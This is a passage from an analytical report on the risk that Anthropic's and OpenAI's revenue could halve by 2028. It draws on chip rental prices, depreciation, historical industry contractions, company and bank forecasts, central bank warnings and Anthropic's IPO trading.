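There is no sign of a general surplus yet. Owners rarely publish how many of their machines are idle, so rental prices are the best public evidence of how heavily the machines are used. In mid-October, Nvidia's H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). In late November, the newer B200 cost about $9.52 an hour, up that week, and the B300 about $10.85, down that week (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)).

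Rents could fall a long way in a surplus. By Matsuoka's formula, an H100 costs 32 cents an hour to run once its owner has paid for it. The owner would rather rent it out for 40 cents an hour, 85% below October's price, than switch it off.

Lower rents would intensify the price war between AI companies. If the open-weight host in the earlier example paid $6 an hour in rent instead of $30, its cost per million tokens would fall from $2 to 40 cents, and it could cut its prices accordingly. Anthropic would have to compete with those prices while paying the old, higher rates for capacity it had already ordered.

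### How quickly do chips lose their value?

A company that buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years reports an expense of $16.7 billion a year. If the chips are useful for only three years, the true expense is $33.3 billion a year. The investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would be useful.

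The H100 is good evidence that AI chips stay useful for more than a few years. Nvidia began shipping it in 2022, and at a rental price of $2.74 an hour, it still brings in $24,000 a year if it is always rented. But that price reflects a shortage, and old chips would be the first to sit idle in a surplus. Owners who are short of electricity may also replace working chips early, because Nvidia's Rubin generation reads about 2.2 times as much data from memory per watt as the H100.

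Faster depreciation would hurt the cloud companies and lenders that own the chips, and they would probably charge more for new capacity or build less of it. It wouldn't directly reduce what customers pay for Claude or ChatGPT.

### Why a surplus is the greater danger

A chip shortage limits growth but can't easily reduce revenue, because new chips add to those already running and scarcity keeps prices up. SK hynix expects the volume of DRAM sold worldwide to grow by about 25% in 2027, so supply will keep rising even in one of the worst years of the shortage. Leaving aside the risk to supply from Taiwan, the chance that scarce chips alone stall the frontier companies' revenue before the end of 2028 is perhaps one in twenty, and the chance that they cause a collapse is well below 1%.

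In a surplus, demand is weak and prices fall at the same time. If token use grew 1.5-fold a year, it would be 2.25 times as high after two years, and prices would have to drop by about 78% for revenue to fall by half. That is a steep fall, but Ramp's average price fell by 41% in six months of 2026, partly because customers moved to cheaper models.

There is perhaps a one in six chance of a general chip surplus before the end of 2028. The chance is low because buyers are still competing for every chip. If a surplus came, revenue would probably stall, and there might be a one in five chance that it would collapse. The overall chance of a collapse caused by a surplus is therefore about 3%, several times the chance of one caused by a shortage, even with the Taiwan case included.

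## What do past industry contractions and current forecasts suggest?

People who expect an AI crash often cite the dot-com bust, when share prices fell much further than most companies' sales. A halving of a whole industry's revenue is rarer, but it has happened, and the memory chip industry came close in 2023.

### Telecoms after 2000

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to double every few months. Traffic doubled only about once a year. By 2002 the companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre, and prices on busy long-distance routes had fallen by about 90%.

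After a 90% price cut, a company has to sell ten times as much to earn the same revenue. If traffic doubles every year, that takes more than three years, and several telecom companies ran out of cash before then. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002, and the long-distance carrier WorldCom followed in July.

The combined revenue of American telecom carriers was about $300 billion in 2001 and only a few per cent lower two years later, because households and offices kept paying their phone bills. The companies that sold equipment to the carriers did much worse. Sales at Lucent, one of the largest, fell 60%, from $21.3 billion in its 2001 financial year to $8.5 billion in 2003.

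Suppose a carrier has 1,000 switches. Each year it replaces 100 old ones and adds 200 to handle growth, so it buys 300. If its traffic stops growing, it needs only the 100 replacements, and the switch maker loses two thirds of its sales even though the carrier hasn't lost any customers. American carriers cut their capital spending roughly in half between 2000 and 2003.

The telecom bust resembles a chip surplus. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the carriers, because customers use up tokens and have to buy more, while Nvidia is more like Lucent. But the AI companies are less secure than the carriers were, because a business can cut its token use much more easily than a household could give up its telephone.

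The fibre survived and later carried cheap video and cloud services. AI chips would be less useful after a crash. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* cites Mihir Kshirsagar's argument that newcomers could buy bargain fibre that lasted for decades, whereas AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. The H100's rental price suggests that chips last somewhat longer than he feared, but nobody expects them to be useful in 2046. Another big difference is that most of the fibre was never switched on, while AI companies in late 2026 are competing for every available chip.

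### Memory chips in 2023

During the pandemic, phone and computer makers stockpiled memory chips in case supplies ran short. When their own sales fell in 2022, they stopped ordering and used up their stockpiles. Prices collapsed because memory factories cost so much to build that their owners keep running them as long as each chip sells for more than it costs to make.

Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023. Nearly all of the decline came from lower prices, since Micron shipped about as much memory as before. It cut capital spending from $12 billion to $7 billion. Worldwide DRAM sales fell from more than $90 billion in 2021 to roughly $50 billion in 2023, a slightly smaller drop than would count as a collapse for the frontier AI companies.

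All three large memory makers survived, and the slump was short. Micron's revenue reached $37.4 billion in 2025, well above its old peak. The slump shows that an industry can lose almost half its revenue in two years even if its product is as useful as ever.

Part of this slump couldn't happen to a company that sells tokens, because nobody can stockpile them. Suppose a phone maker uses 100 memory chips a month and keeps 300 in reserve. If it decides to keep only 100, it can stop buying chips for two months and still make as many phones. A firm that wants its AI agents to keep working has to buy tokens every day. But AI companies and cloud providers can stockpile chips, so their suppliers could go through the same slump again.

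### Solar panels

The solar panel industry offers the closest match to a price war with open-weight models. Chinese manufacturers, encouraged by their government, built so many factories that by 2024 they could make about twice as many panels as the world was installing. Panels from different companies are very similar, so buyers chose mostly on price.

The world installed about 30% more solar power in 2024 than in 2023, but revenue at LONGi, one of the largest solar manufacturers, fell 36%, from 129.5 billion yuan to 82.6 billion. LONGi sold about a tenth more cells and panels, so its average price must have dropped by roughly 40%. Its profit of almost 11 billion yuan turned into a loss of nearly 9 billion, and manufacturers began to delay new factories.

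The price of tokens on Ramp fell by a similar 41% in the six months to September 2026. But Ramp's customers bought about 29% more tokens in October alone, while LONGi's volume grew far less in a whole year. AI companies also release new models every few weeks that customers will pay more for, whereas solar panels improve only slightly each year. If AI progress stopped, the AI industry would be much more like the solar industry.

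### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the 1980s, companies paid for "expert systems", programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $25 million a year by checking that customers' orders included all the right parts. Many developers wrote these programs in a language called Lisp, on computers designed to run it quickly. A good Lisp machine could cost around $100,000.

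By 1987, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp about as well as computers built specifically for it, at a fraction of the price. The market for the specialized computers, which historians usually put at about half a billion dollars a year, disappeared within a few years. Lisp Machines, one of the main manufacturers, went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics, the market leader, followed in 1993.

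Each new rule in an expert system could conflict with old ones, so large systems became expensive to maintain. They also failed on cases that their developers hadn't foreseen. Lisp machines were therefore hurt by a cheap substitute and by the technical limits of expert systems at the same time. Rule-based programs survived as a routine part of business software, but most of the companies that specialised in them did not.

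The Lisp case is the most worrying precedent of the four for OpenAI and Anthropic, because customers kept the software they wanted but stopped paying the companies that had sold them the means to run it. A switch from Claude to an open-weight model on rented machines would have the same effect. However, the Lisp market was tiny and depended heavily on research laboratories and military funding. OpenAI and Anthropic sell about 260 times as much a year, before adjusting for inflation, to a much wider range of customers.

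### How often does revenue halve?

| Seller | Period | Revenue | Prices | Volume | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American telecoms carriers | 2001–2003 | down a few per cent | down about 90% on busy data routes | internet traffic up about fourfold | cut by about half from 2000 |
| Lucent, network equipment | 2001–2003 | −60% | fell | fell | customers cut theirs by about half |
| Micron, memory chips | 2022–2023 | −50% | down by nearly half | about flat | −42% |
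| LONGi, solar panels | 2023–2024 | −36% | down about 40% | up about a tenth | new factories delayed |
| Lisp machine makers | 1987 to early 1990s | almost all lost | undercut by ordinary workstations | collapsed | little to cut |

These cases can't give a base rate, because people remember them for going badly. A fair estimate would also include industries such as cloud computing, where prices fell for years while revenue kept rising.

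Past contractions help show what a revenue collapse requires. Revenue halved only where sales volume was flat or falling. Micron's prices fell by almost half, and it didn't sell more chips to make up for the drop. Lucent's customers stopped expanding. Where volume grew, as it did for LONGi, revenue fell less than prices. LONGi would have had to sell about 75% more in 2024 to keep its revenue steady.

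AI token use has recently grown much faster than that, so history suggests watching volume at least as closely as price. It also suggests that growth can end quickly. Lucent's managers were still forecasting growth in 2000, the year before the company's sales began to collapse.

### What Anthropic and its bankers expect

Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to two people familiar with its finances (Wang, 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). In November, Goldman Sachs forecast revenue of about $685 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*).

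Goldman's forecast and Anthropic's own imply almost the same annual growth, although Stanciuc describes Goldman's as well ahead. The two forecasts are for different years. If Anthropic holds October's pace and takes in $53 billion in 2026, it has to grow by about 92% a year to reach its own forecast of $195 billion in 2028, and then by 87% a year to reach Goldman's figure in 2030.

Goldman expects $586 billion of Anthropic's 2030 revenue to come from businesses and about $100 billion from everyone else. It also expects the company to be spending nearly $400 billion a year on computing by then. That would be 58% of revenue, the same share as in the third quarter of 2026, so Goldman does not assume that computing will get cheaper relative to sales. On its figures, Anthropic would not have positive free cash flow until 2030.

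Goldman was one of the lead banks on Anthropic's share sale, so it had a reason to be optimistic. But Anthropic's forecasts have been fairly accurate over short periods. It projected at least $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter of 2026 and took in just over $11.5 billion. Sources told Reuters that its annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. Reaching that from October's $81 billion would take growth of about 11% a month, slightly less than its growth in October.

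A forecast for 2030 is much less reliable than one for the next quarter. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.6 billion, so there is almost no history to check these growth rates against. Goldman's forecast could be badly wrong without revenue falling, because even half of the $685 billion would be more than four times October's pace.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion lower than previously thought. The disagreement was about how much OpenAI was already earning in September, though people sometimes mistakenly describe it as a cut to the company's forecast.

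On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. On October 8, the *Financial Times* put it at close to $50 billion. According to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), the *Financial Times* traced the higher number to investors who had tried to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's.

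Accounts differ on where the $70 billion figure came from. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors at a separate event, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information attributed it to one investor's estimate, made after Sarah Friar said the run rate had grown 70% in the third quarter.

The estimate may have started from the wrong base. Earlier reports had put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, but that figure included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, and OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April. Growth of 70% from $40 billion gives $68 billion, or "nearly $70 billion".

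OpenAI's quarterly results support the lower figure. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, an annual pace of about $27 billion. If its run rate grew by 70% to reach $50 billion in September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June, close to the second-quarter pace. For the same growth to bring it to $70 billion, it would have had to be about $41 billion at the end of June, more than 50% above that pace.

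Accounting differences are probably too small to explain the whole gap. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* notes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, leaves out sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic earned half of its 2025 revenue through these partners and pays them about 16% of that income, so subtracting the payments would lower its revenue by only about 8%.

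The same week, OpenAI told investors that growth in its business sales would lift annualized revenue to at least $70 billion by the end of December. Because revenue was flat in the autumn, it would have to grow by 40% in December alone to reach that target.

The miss shows that one good quarter is a poor predictor of the next. OpenAI's run rate grew by 70% between June and September and then hardly moved for two months. A projection based on the summer's growth would have been wrong within weeks, and the companies' forecasts for 2028 and 2030 depend on fast growth continuing for years.

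### What worries central banks

Central banks have studied the effects of investors losing confidence in AI, which is different from AI companies losing customers. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) modelled a sharp fall in share prices that begins in the United States after investors become less optimistic about AI's productivity and profits. In this scenario, the damage spreads to Britain mainly by making it harder for companies to borrow and raise money.

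AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares, so these companies are worth about a quarter of the world total. If they lost 40% of their value, the world's stock markets would fall by about 10% even if no other share price changed.

Most of these companies, such as Nvidia and Alphabet, are suppliers or have large businesses besides AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed when the Bank of England did this work. The Bank named three things that could disappoint investors, of which only the last is directly about demand: companies might fail to build enough data centres and chips, lenders might stop financing them, or customers might adopt AI more slowly than expected.

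The Bank of England described the risk of a sharp correction in share prices as high. By the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it was more worried about debt. The Bank found that AI companies were raising money in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways, which made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

Large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Bank of England figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. This could happen even if revenue didn't fall, because companies have borrowed against growth that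 hasn't happened yet.

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, also warns that share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations and that circular deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is. The ECB does not think euro-area banks have large direct exposures to AI, but they could lose money through their links with investment funds and other lenders.

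The International Monetary Fund warned in its October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* that disappointing earnings or productivity gains could end the AI investment boom and cause technology shares to fall abruptly. Gita Gopinath, the fund's former chief economist, estimated that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. Share prices have changed a lot since then, so the losses would be different today.

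All of these estimates describe how bad a crash would be if it happened, not how likely one is. The same would be true of the stress test mentioned in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), because a stress test assumes a shock and then checks whether banks and funds could survive it.

Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has said that AI investment could go wrong if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late or the public loses trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits could ruin a company that has borrowed heavily, even if the sales eventually come.

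### The sell-off in November

In the third week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value. Prices had partly recovered by the 26th. The initial loss was about 30 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't have been a measure of AI companies' lost sales.

Some of the selling had little to do with investors' opinions of AI. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the market's moves larger by reducing their borrowing. When prices fall, a fund may have to sell shares it bought with borrowed money, because its lender or its own rules require it.

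Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which aim to multiply each day's gain or loss on a group of shares, automatically sell when those shares fall. Suppose investors put $100 into a fund designed to double the daily return. The fund borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $180 of shares and still owes $100, so its investors have $80 left. The fund must then reduce its holdings to $160, twice what investors have left, by selling $20 of shares the same day. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further.

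American funds of this kind held about $200 billion in June, far less than the roughly $15 trillion in ordinary share funds, but they all sell on the same day.

### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Anthropic listed in the same week as the sell-off. It had marketed its shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. They rose 17% on the first day, November 19, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below $83, as Terrats reported in *Fortune*'s *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4 they were at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

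The shares therefore lost at least 15% of their value and then gained at least 45% in about two weeks. Anthropic published no new revenue figures in that time. Investors may have learned something from competitors' results or from reports about OpenAI, but Anthropic's own sales can't have swung that much.

Analysts also disagree widely about what the company is worth. The research firm New Constructs valued it at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its value at the offer price. Morningstar put the shares at $92 on November 23, 11% above the offer price. Both firms had much the same accounts to work from, so most of the difference must come from their assumptions about the future.

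Wang explains that those assumptions matter so much because bankers valued Anthropic at a multiple of its forecast revenue. Its profits are too small and irregular to base a valuation on, and they used the forecast for 2028 because the company was growing so fast. The $1.5 trillion valuation was about 7.7 times the revenue projected for that year.

If investors lowered their forecast for 2028 revenue from $195 billion to $150 billion and kept the same multiple, Anthropic's value would drop 23%, to about $1.15 trillion. If they also became more cautious and paid only five times revenue, the company would be worth $750 billion, half its value at listing. The press would call this a crash, even though Anthropic's revenue would still be growing by about 68% a year, to almost three times its 2026 level.

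Share prices can also fail to reflect real trouble. Investors might overlook a slowdown until the company publishes its quarterly results, or dismiss it because they expect a better model soon. On December 4, the news about OpenAI hurt its suppliers' shares much more than Anthropic's, perhaps because investors thought Anthropic was winning OpenAI's customers. An industry-wide slowdown would at first affect share prices in the same way if investors again assumed that customers were moving to a rival.

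Share prices matter more as a possible cause of falling revenue than as evidence of it, because they affect how much money OpenAI and its start-up customers can raise. These effects take months, so a fall that reverses within two weeks probably does little harm.

### Where the forecasts leave a gap

Anthropic, its bankers and the central banks all start from the fact that investors are paying for revenue that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic and Goldman expect most of it to arrive. The Bank of England and the ECB worry about how many companies and lenders would be in trouble if it came late, though they don't predict a shortfall.

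None of this gives a probability that the frontier companies' revenue will halve. The companies' projections are single figures or narrow ranges for what they expect if things go well. The central banks' descriptions of risks as "high" or "increasingly likely" refer to share prices and financial stress. Even a precise probability of a stock-market crash would at best be an upper estimate of the probability of a revenue collapse, and not a strict one, because revenue could fall before investors noticed.

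A prediction market or a panel of forecasters could fill this gap if the question were worded carefully. They could be asked, "Will the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in calendar year 2028 be less than half of their combined revenue in 2026?" This would be better than "Will the AI bubble burst?", which is too vague, or a question about Nvidia's share price, which wouldn't measure the two companies' revenue. The question would need rules for mergers, sales through cloud partners, and what happens if OpenAI never publishes audited accounts.

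Even that question would leave out Google, whose AI revenue is mixed with its other sales. It would also miss a collapse that began in 2028, after two more years of growth. Because the question wouldn't settle until early 2029, traders might not want to tie up their money for that long, so the price could be a poor guide to what people believed. Forecasters who explained their numbers would be more useful, because readers could check whether they expected a price war, a chip surplus or a lost technical lead.
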